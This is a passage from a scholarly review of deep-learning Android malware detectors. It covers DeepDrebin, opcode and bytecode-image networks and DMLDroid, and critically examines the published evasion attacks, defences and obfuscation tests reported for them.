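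Some of this success comes from test apps whose feature vectors were identical to those of different apps in the training data. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) found that roughly 10% to 40% of each month's test apps had the same vector as a training app. When they removed those test apps, the contrastive classifier's lead over the linear SVM on the newer data shrank from 15.9 points of F1 to 2.6 with 50 labels a month, and from 9.1 to 6.3 with 200. On the older data, the lead hardly changed. Removing apps can also change the share of malware, which affects F1, so Liu and colleagues checked the average of the detection rate and the share of benign apps correctly identified. With 50 labels, the lead on that measure fell from 9.4 points to 0.9. The contrastive classifier still led in every comparison,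 but with few labels, most of its advantage on the newer data came from recognizing repeated vectors.

The contrastive classifier lost its advantage over DeepDrebin when Herzog and colleagues tested both on apps from 2022 to 2024. Its F1 was 38.1%, against 37.5% for DeepDrebin, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. This may be because the two studies labeled malware differently. Chen and colleagues counted an app in their newer data as malware only if more than 15 antivirus engines detected it, whereas Herzog and colleagues required two, which keeps many apps that are harder to classify.

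### Looking inside the network

Accuracy alone can't show what the hidden units respond to. Most attempts to explain these networks skip the units and trace a verdict straight back to the input features. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt DeepDrebin, which detected 92.4% of the malware in their test, and compared six such methods. One of the two they recommend is integrated gradients. It starts from an empty app, with zeros everywhere, moves in small steps to the real app, and adds up how strongly the score reacts to each feature along the way:

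rₖ = xₖ ∫₀¹ ∂s(αx)/∂xₖ dα

Here rₖ is the relevance of feature k, and α runs from 0 (the empty app) to 1 (the real one). For a linear score, rₖ is the weight of the feature if the app has it, which is how Drebin explains its verdicts. For a network, rₖ also depends on the app's other features. In the example with two pairs, h₁ stays at zero for the app (1,1,0,0) until α reaches one half and then rises to 1, so features 1 and 2 each get a relevance of 0.5. In the app (1,0,1,0), feature 1 gets 0. A linear score with a weight of 0.5 on each of features 1 and 2 would give the first app the same explanation, so a reader can't tell from a list of relevant features that they count only together.

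For malicious apps, Warnecke and colleagues found that features such as SEND_SMS had the most influence, much as in Drebin. For benign apps, the influential features included the touchscreen, the app launcher and the INTERNET permission. These have little to do with security, and Warnecke and colleagues consider them artefacts of how the dataset was assembled. At least some of what DeepDrebin learned therefore reflects the Drebin dataset and may not hold for apps from elsewhere.

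*DeepXplore* reports the share of units in each retrained network that responded strongly to at least one of ten random apps. A strong response was an output above 0.75, on a scale from 0 for the lowest output in the layer to 1 for the highest. The share was 16.8% in the network with two layers of 200 units, and 10% and 28.6% in the two smaller networks. Strong responses are evidently rare, and any one app produces them in a small part of the network. However, the threshold is high, and units below it still pass their output on.

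Knowing whether similar apps activate the same units would be more informative, but the researchers tested for such overlap only in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active units on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Two apps from one malware family may not show the same pattern, because their feature vectors are very different from images.

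Herzog and colleagues studied the 200 units of DeepDrebin's first hidden layer. For each unit, they calculated how much the malware score changes when the unit's input rises slightly, and averaged this over the training apps. DeepDrebin has both units with a positive average, which they call malware units, and units with a negative average, which they call benign units. Before any attack, its malware units were active in 28% of apps on average.

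So the network's score balances evidence that an app is malicious against evidence that it is benign. The division into malware and benign units is rough, however, because the second-layer ReLUs switch on and off from app to app, so a unit that raises one app's score may lower another's. The sign of the average also doesn't show which features a unit combines, or whether any of the 200 units responds only to a pair of features, as h₁ does in the example.

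## Attacking the feed-forward network with a few added features

An attacker can evade Drebin using only a sorted list of its weights. This does not work for DeepDrebin, where a feature's effect on the score depends on which hidden units the app activates, so Grosse and colleagues used gradients instead. For a given app, the gradient shows how strongly adding each absent feature would push the verdict towards benign.

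Grosse and colleagues adapted a white-box attack that Papernot and others had designed for images, where it made a network misread up to 97% of handwritten digits. Later papers often call the attack JSMA, after the Jacobian, the table of gradients it uses. To keep the malware working, Grosse and colleagues removed no features and added only ones from the manifest. They could choose from about 234,000 of the 545,333 feature positions and added at most 20 features per app. The attack works in feature space, and they report no tests of rebuilt apps.

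### Ranking features by gradient

The network gives each app a probability F₁ of being malicious and F₀ = 1 − F₁ of being benign. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∂F₀/∂xⱼ for every manifest feature j that the app lacks.
2. Give up if no gradient is positive.
3. Otherwise, set the feature with the largest gradient to 1.
4. Stop if F₀ is now above 50% or the app has gained 20 features. If not, return to step 1.

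Since F₀ = 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the malicious output minus the benign one, the gradient is

∂F₀/∂xⱼ = −F₀F₁ × ∂s/∂xⱼ

The factor F₀F₁ is the same for every feature, so the largest gradient belongs to the feature that lowers s fastest. How fast that is depends on the feature's embedding wⱼ, its column of 200 numbers in the first layer:

∂s/∂xⱼ = Σ vᵤwⱼᵤ, summed over the 200 units u in the first hidden layer

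Here vᵤ is the rate at which s rises with the input to unit u, and it is zero if the unit is off. These rates don't depend on j, so computing them once is enough to rank all the features. They change only when a unit in either hidden layer switches on or off. Until then, the network is a linear function and the attack amounts to sorting Drebin's weights. Grosse and colleagues cite a similar explanation by Goodfellow and others, who argued that networks are easy to fool because their components are linear, even though the whole network isn't.

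But adding a feature can switch units on or off, which changes the gradient, so the attacker recomputes it after every addition. For the same reason, the attack doesn't always find the fewest additions, whereas sorting does for a linear detector. It also misses features that act only through inactive units, because their gradient is zero even if adding two of them together would switch on a unit that lowers the score. Some apps that are still detected after this attack might evade the network with a different set of 20 additions, so the measured success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within these limits.

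### How one addition can hide two features

In the earlier example with two pairs of features, an app was malicious if it had both features of either pair, and one hidden unit responded to each pair. Now add a fifth feature, common in benign apps, with a weight of −1 into both units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₅ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − 1)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The app (1,1,0,0,0) has the first pair, so h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score s is 0.5. The network gives it a 62% probability of being malicious. Features 3 and 4 act only through h₂, which is off, so their gradients are zero. Feature 5 lowers h₁, and its gradient is 0.62 × 0.38 × 1, or about 0.24. When the attacker adds feature 5, the input to h₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the unit switches off. The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the network classifies the app as benign even though it still has both malicious features.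 Herzog and colleagues call this effect cancellation.

An app with both pairs, (1,1,1,1,0), starts from a higher score of 1.5. Adding feature 5 switches off both units and again lowers the score to −0.5. In a linear detector, a feature lowers every app's score by the same amount, so an app with more malicious features needs more additions to hide it. In this network, adding feature 5 is enough to hide both apps, because it lowers the first app's score by 1 and the second's by 2.

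The gradient can also overestimate the effect of adding a feature. If feature 5 had a weight of −3 into both units, the predicted drop in s for the app with one pair would be 3. The actual drop would still be only 1, because a ReLU's output can't go below zero.

### Success rates and depth

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 of the 36 networks they had trained, with success rates ranging from 35.3% to 84.0%. These figures come from the results table in the 2016 version of their paper. The text of that version wrongly gives the lowest rate as about 50% and in one place rounds the highest up to 85%.

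The next table shows the networks with 200 units per layer, trained on batches containing 40% malware. The last column is each network's detection rate before the attack multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| Hidden layers | Attack success rate | Average additions | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81.9% | 11.5 | 17% |
| Two | 64.0% | 14.8 | 33% |
| Three | 71.3% | 13.1 | 26% |
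| Four | 62.7% | 14.6 | 32% |

The network with one hidden layer was the easiest to evade. It was also easier to evade than the two-layer network when both were trained on batches that were half malware, with attack success rates of 79% and 69%. Beyond two layers, there is no steady trend. The attack had its lowest success rate against the four-layer network, but that network had missed more malware to begin with, so after the attack it detected slightly less than the two-layer one. These results give no reason to expect a deeper network to be harder or easier to evade.

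The share of malware in the training batches mattered at least as much as depth. For a network with two layers of 10 units, raising that share from 40% to 50% raised the attack's success rate from 56% to 84%, a bigger increase than any between depths. Grosse and colleagues thought that more malware in training generally made networks harder to fool, but their table supports this only up to a share of 40%. Going from 30% to 40% lowered the success rate in seven of eight architectures, but going from 40% to 50% raised it in six of nine.

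The hardest network to evade had a layer of 200 units followed by one of 10. It also flagged 5.8% of benign apps, compared with 3.2% for the standard network. It may be harder to evade simply because it flags apps more readily, so an attacker has to change an app more to get it past the network. The comparison would be fairer if all the networks had the same false positive rate. But the difference in false positives can't be the whole explanation, since the network that was easiest to evade flagged 5.1% of benign apps.

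*Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the later conference version, covers only the two-layer network with 200 units per layer and reports success rates of 63% to 69%. The lower rate counts only malware that the network detected before the attack, although the abstract describes it as 63% of all malware. The network with that rate had already missed 9.7% of the malware, so the attack hid about 57% of the total.

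In the 2017 version, the attack used only 89 of the roughly 234,000 available features. It added permissions most often, in roughly 30% to 45% of cases, and for each of three networks it added one particular feature to more than 80% of the malicious apps. If the best addition depended strongly on an app's other features, the choices should have varied more. DeepDrebin can learn combinations of features, but many of its benign features seem to lower the score of almost any app, much as features with negative weights do in Drebin.

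### Defences on the Drebin data

Grosse and colleagues tried several defences on the standard two-layer network. One was to train it on fewer features, which gives an attacker fewer to add but makes the network rely more on each. Most networks trained this way were easier to evade. With manifest features alone, the attack's success rate reached 99%, perhaps because the attacker could then add any feature the network used. Removing rare features lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points in one case, but not consistently.

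They also ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's presence or absence reveals about the label. Attacks on networks trained on up to 1,600 of the most informative features succeeded at least 70% of the time, with about 12.5 added features on average. With around 1,700 features, the success rate dropped to about 60%, close to that of the full network, but networks with almost the same number of features gave very different results. When networks were trained on the least informative features, attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average. This fits Demontis and colleagues' argument that linear detectors are easier to evade when they rely heavily on a few features.

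Distillation was more promising. The defender trains one network as usual, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities instead of on labels of 0 or 1. A temperature T softens these probabilities:

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

An app with s = 2 has a probability of 88% at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10, the temperature given in the 2017 version. Softer labels like this are meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes. Higher temperatures, such as those commonly used for images, hurt accuracy badly.

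Distillation cut the attack success rate to around 40%. In the best case, the rate fell from 64% to 38.5%. Accuracy fell to between 93% and 95%, below the 95.7% that a detector would reach on these data by calling every app benign. The distilled networks also missed much more malware before any attack, so part of the improvement may come from already missing the borderline malware that was easiest to hide.

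For images, distillation had brought the success rate of the original attack down to about 5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced stronger attacks that fooled distilled networks on every image tested. The 40% for malware was also measured against one particular attack, and a stronger one might well succeed more often.

The last defence was a small amount of adversarial training. Grosse and colleagues made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples, labelled them as malicious, mixed them with benign apps and trained the network on that one batch. With 30% malware in the batches, 100 examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to 79%. With 50% malware, 250 examples lowered it from 69% to 68%, and fewer made little difference.

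Both versions overstate this result by calling it a consistent improvement. The starting figure of 73% conflicts with the main results table, where the attack succeeds 63% of the time against the same kind of network, and neither version explains the difference. If it comes from training the network again, chance alone can move the result by ten points, more than adversarial training did. The 2017 version suggests that too many adversarial examples made the network overfit to one style of attack. A single batch of these examples is a weak test of adversarial training, and later researchers repeat the process throughout training.

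### Other datasets and attacks

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences on two datasets. They reduced the Drebin data to 500 features. The other dataset, APDS, has only 398 apps, half of them malicious, and its 330 features are all permissions. They trained a separate network on each dataset, with four hidden layers of 128 to 300 units.

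The table shows the share of malicious apps that each network classified as benign. This share includes malware that the networks missed without an attack, so it isn't quite an attack success rate.

| Attack | Drebin, 500 features | APDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack, up to 25 additions | 32.8% | 100% |
| Random choice among features that point to benign | 6.0% | 11.7% |
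| MalGAN | 0% | 77.1% |

Excluding malware that the network already missed before the attack, the attack's success rate on the Drebin data is about 29%, less than half of what Grosse and colleagues found for most of their networks. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting 500 features left the attack fewer features to use. Grosse and colleagues found the opposite when they reduced the number of features, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether using fewer features helps. The share of malware that this network missed without an attack is also uncertain, because Podschwadt and Takabi give figures between 1% and 10%.

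The random additions barely helped the attacker on either dataset, so the choice of features matters. The number of additions is a poor predictor of success. MalGAN, which trains a second neural network to generate the changes, altered an average of 227 features per app on the Drebin data, and the detector caught even the malware it had previously missed.

Another attack in the comparison, BCA, adds the feature that raises the training loss fastest. For a detector with two classes, the loss on a malicious app is −log F₁, and its gradient is −F₀ × ∂s/∂xⱼ. This ranks the features the same way as Grosse and colleagues' attack, so the two attacks should make the same choices. Yet BCA got only 13.7% of the APDS malware past the detector, while Grosse and colleagues' attack got 100% past it. The gap presumably comes from the number of steps or another implementation detail. In a later study, *PAD*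 (2023), the two attacks' results differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on networks without an extra detector for adversarial examples.

Podschwadt and Takabi's results for the defences match the APDS network only. With distillation, every malicious app still evaded detection. On the Drebin data, the distilled network flagged every benign app, so it was useless even without an attack. Combining three networks of different shapes also left the success rate of Grosse and colleagues' attack at 100%. Switching off random features did the same, and it caused the detector to miss 86% of the malware even without an attack.

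Adversarial training did much better, cutting the share of malware that evaded detection under this attack from 100% to 27.5%, even though the training examples came from a different gradient attack. It gave little protection against MalGAN, under which 62.5% of malware still evaded detection, and none against an attack that removed features that indicated malware. The APDS test set had only about 50 malicious apps, so each app changes the rate by about two percentage points, but the small sample can't explain a drop of more than 70 points.

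An undefended network did even worse in *PAD*, which used 10,000 features. The network had two layers of 200 units, like DeepDrebin, but a smoother activation function. *PAD* ran Grosse and colleagues' attack for up to 100 steps and let it add code features as well as manifest features. The network then detected none of the malware in either a version of the Drebin data or a second dataset with apps from 2011 to 2018. Networks with various kinds of adversarial training still detected between 9% and 91% of the malware.

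The higher limit on additions probably isn't the main reason for the complete failure, since about 20 steps were enough to evade several versions of the network with added defences. The wider choice of additions and the smaller set of features may have mattered more. The standard network of Grosse and colleagues still detected one-third of the malware, but that result depended on the limits they had set for the attacker.

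### No classical model to compare with

Grosse and colleagues compared their neural networks' ordinary accuracy with Drebin's, but they never ran the attack on Drebin, random forests or any other classical model. A 64% success rate therefore shows that the network is vulnerable, but not whether it is more vulnerable than the simpler detectors it might replace.

Results from other studies can't fill the gap. Demontis and colleagues lowered Drebin's detection rate to 60% with two changes per app, while the attack on DeepDrebin needed about 15 additions on average. This doesn't establish that the network is more robust, because Demontis and colleagues' attacker could also remove code features, and their Drebin used 10,000 features instead of 545,333. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) reports that an additions-only attack of the same type, prepared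 on a surrogate model, had a 100% success rate against linear Drebin. That matches the result for the neural network in *PAD*, but neither study used the same data and limits as Grosse and colleagues. A fair comparison has to give the attacker the same apps, features and permitted changes against every model.

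## Networks that learn from bytecode

DeepDrebin uses features that people chose, but other networks learn directly from an app's bytecode. These networks should be more likely than DeepDrebin to learn a hierarchy of features across successive layers. But most of them have few layers, and simpler models often perform as well.

### Reading an app as a sequence of instructions

McLaughlin, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Android Malware Detection*, treated an app's code as a text to classify. Each bytecode instruction consists of an opcode, which gives the operation (such as moving a value or calling a method), and operands, which specify what it applies to. The researchers disassembled each app, discarded the operands and joined the opcodes of all its methods into one long sequence. Android's bytecode had 218 opcodes at the time.

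Without operands, an instruction that calls a method omits the method's name, so a call that sends a text message can look the same as one that draws a button. The input also lacks permissions and hostnames. This network uses no hand-picked list of suspicious items, but its input contains less information about an app's behaviour than Drebin's features do.

The network processes the sequence in four steps:

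1. An embedding table replaces each opcode with eight numbers. The numbers are random at first, and training adjusts them along with the other weights.
2. Each of 64 convolution filters moves along the sequence and computes one output for every run of eight instructions. If pᵢ is the embedding of instruction i, the output at that position is aᵢ = ReLU(b + u₀·pᵢ + u₁·pᵢ₊₁ + … + u₇·pᵢ₊₇). The filter uses the same weights u₀ to u₇ and bias b at every position.
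3. Maximum pooling keeps only the largest output of each filter, so an app of any length ends up as 64 numbers.
4. A hidden layer of 16 ReLU units combines these numbers, and softmax turns the result into a probability that the app is malicious.

Suppose a filter covers only three instructions and adds 1 for each match with the run "load a constant, call a method, move the result". With a bias of −2, its output is 1 for the complete run and 0 if only two of the three match. The run "call a method, load a constant, move the result" matches only in the last position, so it also gives 0. Drebin's feature vector can't distinguish these two runs because it doesn't record order. After pooling, the filter's value is 1 if the run occurs anywhere in the app, no matter how many times.

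Code added elsewhere in the app can't lower a filter's maximum output, so other researchers have used maximum pooling as a defence. But added code can still raise the output of filters that indicate a benign app.

Real filters are less strict than the one in the example. The network describes each of the 218 opcodes with only eight numbers, and opcodes with similar embeddings have similar effects on a filter, so each filter responds to a group of similar runs. Older detectors listed every distinct run of n opcodes, called an n-gram, as a separate feature. The smallest dataset in the study contained 286,471 distinct runs of three, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible runs of eight. The convolutional network works without such a list. By its stated layer sizes, it has only about 7,000 weights and biases (the paper reports tens of thousands), while DeepDrebin has 109 million weights in its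 first layer alone.

### What stacking would add

A filter in a second convolutional layer would take eight neighbouring outputs of the first layer as its input. The first of these covers instructions 1 to 8 and the last covers instructions 8 to 15, so the second filter would respond to 15 instructions in all. In general, L stacked layers of filters of length s cover

1 + L(s − 1)

instructions. Three layers of length-8 filters would cover 22, and covering 100 would take 15 layers. A unit in the second layer could respond to several short patterns in a particular arrangement.

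The formulas allow for any number of convolutional layers, but McLaughlin and colleagues used one in all their experiments because they had few training apps and worried about overfitting. Their hidden layer can combine the 64 maxima, but the maxima don't show where in the app the runs of instructions occurred or in what order. The network's features are therefore limited to short runs of instructions and unordered combinations of them.

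### Accuracy, with and without order

The smallest dataset has 2,123 apps, with malware from the Android Malware Genome project, a widely used early collection. The two larger datasets, with 6,102 and 19,170 apps, come from the security company McAfee. Each test used a random 10% of the apps. The table compares F1 scores. Opcode counts record how often each opcode occurs but not their order.

| Detector | Genome data | McAfee data, 6,102 apps | McAfee data, 19,170 apps |
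|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Opcode counts | 0.95 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Runs of three opcodes | 0.98 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Hand-built features, from other studies | 0.92 | 0.96–0.97 | not tested |

On the 6,102 McAfee apps, the network did slightly worse than a detector that only counts opcodes, so anything its filters learned about opcode order helped little there. The Genome test set had only about 212 apps, so the differences in that column amount to a few apps.

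The hand-built features were mostly API calls, permissions, intents and commands. They did much better than opcodes on McAfee's malware and somewhat worse on the Genome malware. Those studies used different samples from the same sources, so the comparison is only approximate, but a gap of almost 20 points on the McAfee data is hard to explain by sampling. The network probably lacked information it needed, such as which methods an app calls.

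The network's F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when the McAfee dataset tripled in size, and its error on unseen apps was still falling at the largest training size. The n-gram detector was too slow for McLaughlin and colleagues to run on the biggest dataset. Their network classified about 3,000 apps per second, while the n-gram detector classified six when using runs of three opcodes. These speeds exclude disassembly. In a later experiment, disassembly took about 11 hours on 29 machines, and classification took one hour on a single graphics processor.

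That later experiment was also the hardest test. The network, trained on the largest McAfee dataset, classified 96,412 apps from Google Play and 24,103 malicious apps from other collections. Each test used equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the network reached 69%. It detected 74% of the malware with a precision of 67%, so it also flagged about 36% of the benign apps. No app store could use a detector that flags so many harmless apps, though McLaughlin and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method could work in realistic conditions.

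Opcodes are still useful in simpler models. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection*, rebuilt 18 earlier detectors and tested them on 124,000 apps, most of them from 2019 to 2021. Opcodes and API calls were the most useful static features, and random forests generally outperformed more complex deep networks.

It is also unclear what the filters respond to. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that training may give similar embeddings to opcodes with similar functions, but they didn't examine the embeddings or the filters. Two of them, McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon, later used the idea in *Data Augmentation for Opcode Sequence Based Malware Detection* (2021). They measured the similarity of opcodes with a detector's own embedding layer and used those similarities to generate altered training sequences. But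 two opcodes may have similar embeddings because they affect the verdict similarly, even if they do different things.

### Pretraining a deep belief network

An earlier detector, *Droid-Sec* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2014), is often cited as the start of deep learning for Android malware. Its network used 202 hand-picked features rather than bytecode sequences. These were 120 permissions, 64 sensitive API calls and 18 kinds of behaviour recorded while the app ran.

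Their network was a deep belief network, which learns in two phases. The first phase uses no labels. Each layer learns hidden values from which it can roughly reconstruct its input, and those values become the training data for the next layer. This phase could in principle find features that often occur together before the network is trained to recognise malicious apps. The second phase adjusts all the weights using labelled apps, as in ordinary training.

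Trained on 300 apps and tested on 200, the deep belief network was 96.5% accurate, compared with 80% for an SVM and 79.5% for an ordinary neural network. That version had three layers. Two layers gave 89.5% and six gave 94%, but each test app accounts for half a percentage point, and 96.5% was the highest result among seven designs.

The advantage was smaller in a larger follow-up, *DroidDetector* (Yuan, Lu and Xue, 2016), which used 192 similar features and 1,760 apps each for training and testing. The best deep belief network had an accuracy of 96.76%, compared with 92.84% for the SVM. A version with a single hidden layer reached 96.48%, a difference of about five test apps, so depth contributed almost nothing. Logistic regression, a linear model, scored a surprisingly low 71%, which casts some doubt on how well the simpler models were set up. Neither study included a random forest or boosted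 trees.

*DroidDetector* also tries to explain which features the network uses. It reports, for example, that malware reads the phone's identity and text messages far more often than benign apps do. But these results come from counting features in the apps rather than examining the network, so they don't show what the network learned.

### Treating bytecode as an image

Image-based detectors work directly on the bytes of the bytecode file, without disassembling it. *BinCtx* (2025) shows why this might work. It turns the bytes into coloured pixels, and the resulting textures are similar within a malware family but differ between families. Some unwanted behaviour, such as disruptive advertising or deceptive payments, may not leave such regular patterns, so *BinCtx* also uses the manifest and network addresses.

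*DexRay* (Daoudi, Samhi and colleagues, 2021) has a deliberately simple design. It joins an app's bytecode files into one row of bytes, treats each byte as a grey pixel and resizes the row to 16,384 pixels. Many other detectors fold the bytes into a rectangle, which places unrelated bytes above one another, so a two-dimensional filter treats them as neighbours.

DexRay has two convolutional layers with filters 12 pixels long, each followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest of every 12 values. The layers form a small hierarchy, in which each output of the first pooling step depends on 23 pixels and each output of the second on 287. Pooling increases this number much faster than convolution alone would. But DexRay resizes the bytecode image before the first layer, and in an app with 4 megabytes of bytecode, each pixel represents 256 bytes. Unlike the opcode network, DexRay therefore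 can't learn patterns of individual instructions from such an app.

DexRay had an F1 of 0.96 on 61,809 malicious and 96,994 benign apps, the same as Drebin. DexRay did equally well when trained on apps from 2019 and tested on apps from early 2020, though a few months is a short time for drift.

Shrinking the image to 256 pixels lowered DexRay's score by at most about five points. At that size, each pixel of the 4-megabyte example represents 16 kilobytes of code, so much of DexRay's accuracy must come from the coarse layout of the file. Daoudi and colleagues ask what such detectors learn, and compare the problem to a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to recognize snow.

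Simpler models have since matched or slightly beaten DexRay on its own data. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, gave several models 2,919 Drebin-style features from the same apps. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, had an F1 of 0.98, and a random forest had 0.97. DetectBERT, a much larger network that reads disassembled code with a pretrained language model, also had 0.97. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each app like the most similar training apps, had 0.97. This last result may mean that many test apps closely resemble training apps, which would make the dataset a poor test of what any of the models learned.

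### Obfuscation as a test of learned features

Obfuscation rewrites code to make it harder to read without changing what it does. Developers use it to protect legitimate apps as well as to hide malware. It is a good test of learned features because a detector that has learned to recognize malicious behaviour should classify an app the same way before and after obfuscation.

Daoudi and colleagues ran this test on DexRay and Drebin, using the same apps for both. They used an automatic tool to apply seven changes at once, including renaming, encrypting text strings and calling methods indirectly. Both detectors had been trained only on the original apps.

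| Share of malware detected | DexRay | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Original apps | 95% | 94% |
| Obfuscated apps, originals not in training | 13% | 90% |
| Obfuscated apps, originals mostly in training | 17% | 91% |
| New obfuscated apps, after training on obfuscated copies of a quarter of the training apps | 92% | 93% |

DexRay missed most of the obfuscated malware even when it had been trained on the original versions. Drebin's performance barely dropped, because obfuscation doesn't change some of its features, such as the requested permissions. The result therefore reflects Drebin's features more than its use of a linear model. DeepDrebin, which uses the same features, might have done just as well.

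Training DexRay on obfuscated apps almost completely solved the problem of detecting them. But the same tool, with the same settings, obfuscated both the training and test apps, so the result doesn't show that DexRay would work on apps obfuscated with a different tool.

McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test their opcode network on obfuscated apps. Renaming should not affect it, because names are operands, which the network never receives. Changes to the instructions could alter the opcode sequences its filters respond to, but the experiments don't show how much this would affect detection.

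Results for other image-based detectors conflict. *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of twelve detectors in which obfuscation severely affected two kinds of bytecode image. One was the Markov image, which records how often each byte value follows another. But another team reported 99.65% accuracy on obfuscated malware with a network that also used Markov images. The training data and obfuscation tool may matter as much as the type of image.

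### DMLDroid: three networks in one

Adversarial changes are harder to study on bytecode than on ordinary images. An image-based detector has gradients for every pixel, but each pixel stands for bytes of code, and changing those bytes freely would usually break the app. None of the three studies (the opcode study, *Droid-Sec* and *DexRay*) includes an adversarial attack.

Doan and colleagues did attack a detector that uses bytecode, though without attacking the bytecode itself. Their detector, DMLDroid, combines three networks, each of which describes an app with 128 numbers:

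- A feed-forward network receives permissions, intents and other manifest entries, compressed from 10,590 features to 966 numbers.
- A convolutional network receives a 64 × 64 image of the bytecode. The file's header supplies the red channel, its lists of names and classes the green, and its data section the blue. This is meant to preserve the file's overall layout when obfuscation changes the details.
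- DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, receives a sequence of API calls taken from the app's call graph, which records which functions call which.

They tried five ways of combining the three descriptions. The simplest places them end to end. The most successful, dynamic weighted fusion, computes a score sₘ for each description vₘ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

sₘ = wₘ·vₘ, αₘ = e^sₘ / Σ e^s

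It then multiplies each description by its weight αₘ and combines the results. Training sets the values in wₘ, but the weights αₘ differ from app to app.

For the attack, a generator network learned which permissions and intents to add or remove so that the permissions network would classify malware as benign. The attacker could see only that network's classifications, and the attack did not change the bytecode image or the API calls. Doan and colleagues ran the altered apps in an emulator, and over 95% still worked and kept their malicious behaviour.

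The table shows the share of malware detected. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and the sizes of the two classes, and apply to unaltered apps.

| Detector | False positive rate | Unaltered | Code obfuscation | Attack on permissions and intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions network alone | 7% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Image network alone | 13% | 97.2% | 89.8% | 97.9% |
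| API network alone | 28% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| All three, end to end | 5% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 63.0% |
| Permissions and image, weighted | 3% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Image and API, weighted | 9% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| All three, weighted | 3% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Doan and colleagues didn't use adversarial training, so the defence here is the weighted fusion. With weighted fusion, detection stayed above 99% under attack. When the three descriptions were placed end to end instead, the attack cut detection from 98.6% to 63%.

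The weighted pair of image and API networks is almost as hard to evade, because it doesn't use anything the attacker changed. Adding permissions mainly reduces false positives, from 9% to 3%. This doesn't show that DMLDroid could withstand an attack aimed at all three inputs, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attack on several inputs at once.

It is also unclear why the weighted fusion works with three networks but fails so badly with permissions and images alone. Doan and colleagues argue that the weights can't fully exclude a compromised input when there are only two, but scores of 5 and −5 would give the second input a weight of less than 0.01%. They don't report the actual weights, and they trained the detector on unaltered apps, so nothing in training would have led it to give altered permissions less weight. The result could also be due to chance, since they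 used one dataset and didn't repeat the training runs.

The obfuscation results are also puzzling. The image network detected 89.8% of the malware when the tool changed only the code's structure, but 98.2% when the tool also renamed and encrypted parts of the app. Doan and colleagues suggest that encryption leaves recognizable patterns. If so, the network may partly be detecting the obfuscation tool and could flag benign apps that use encryption.

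DMLDroid did much better than two earlier detectors that also combine several inputs. Under code obfuscation, detection fell from 98.6% to 73.1% for one of them and from 93.2% to 61.9% for the other, Chimera. Doan and colleagues had to rebuild Chimera from its published description with somewhat different features, so the original might have done better.

The extra protection makes classification much slower. The permissions network took 0.12 minutes to classify the test set of about 5,000 apps, while the API network took 33 minutes. High scores are also easy to reach on this data, because 76% of the apps are malicious and a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of 86%.

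Doan and colleagues compared DMLDroid only with other neural networks, not with a linear model, random forest or boosted trees trained on the same apps. Their results therefore don't show whether deep networks resist this attack better than classical models. A random forest trained on API calls alone would also be immune to the attack, which leaves those calls unchanged, and would probably run much faster than DistilBERT.

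## Early comparisons of neural networks with classical models

In 2017, Abaid and colleagues used the same malicious apps to attack a neural network and three classical models, all trained on Drebin's features. They concluded that non-linear models are more resilient than linear ones, and that replacing Drebin's SVM with a random forest would greatly improve it. Later results support part of this, but the experiment is weak evidence because the researchers never tested the network against an attack designed for it, and the forest may have detected very little malware even before the attack.

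### Eight attackers and four models

The models were a linear SVM, logistic regression (also a linear model, but one that turns its score into a probability), a random forest and a neural network. Attackers differed in whether they knew the training data, the feature set and the learning algorithm, which gives eight combinations. An attacker who lacked the training data used a substitute set of 3,862 benign and 1,788 malicious apps. An attacker who didn't know the feature set guessed that it consisted of permissions and API calls. An attacker who didn't know the algorithm trained some other model as a surrogate.

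Each attacker used their own copy of the detector to rank the features, then added and removed features in the vectors of the same 1,010 apps, all of which the SVM had detected. The SVM's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% against attackers who knew the training data or the feature set, and to 12% against a blind attacker, who knew none of the three, while logistic regression's detection rate fell slightly more slowly.

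The blind attacker reduced the network's detection rate to as low as 23%. The forest's detection rate never fell below 78% under the same attack, and it hardly changed against any attacker who had to guess the features.

### A network attacked only through surrogates

An attacker who knows that the target is a linear SVM can train another one and inspect its weights. Abaid and colleagues argued that this doesn't work for a neural network, because its weights don't correspond to individual features. They therefore left out the four attackers who knew the algorithm, and they tested the network only against attacks built on an SVM, logistic regression or a random forest. But Grosse and colleagues had ranked features by a network's gradient the year before.

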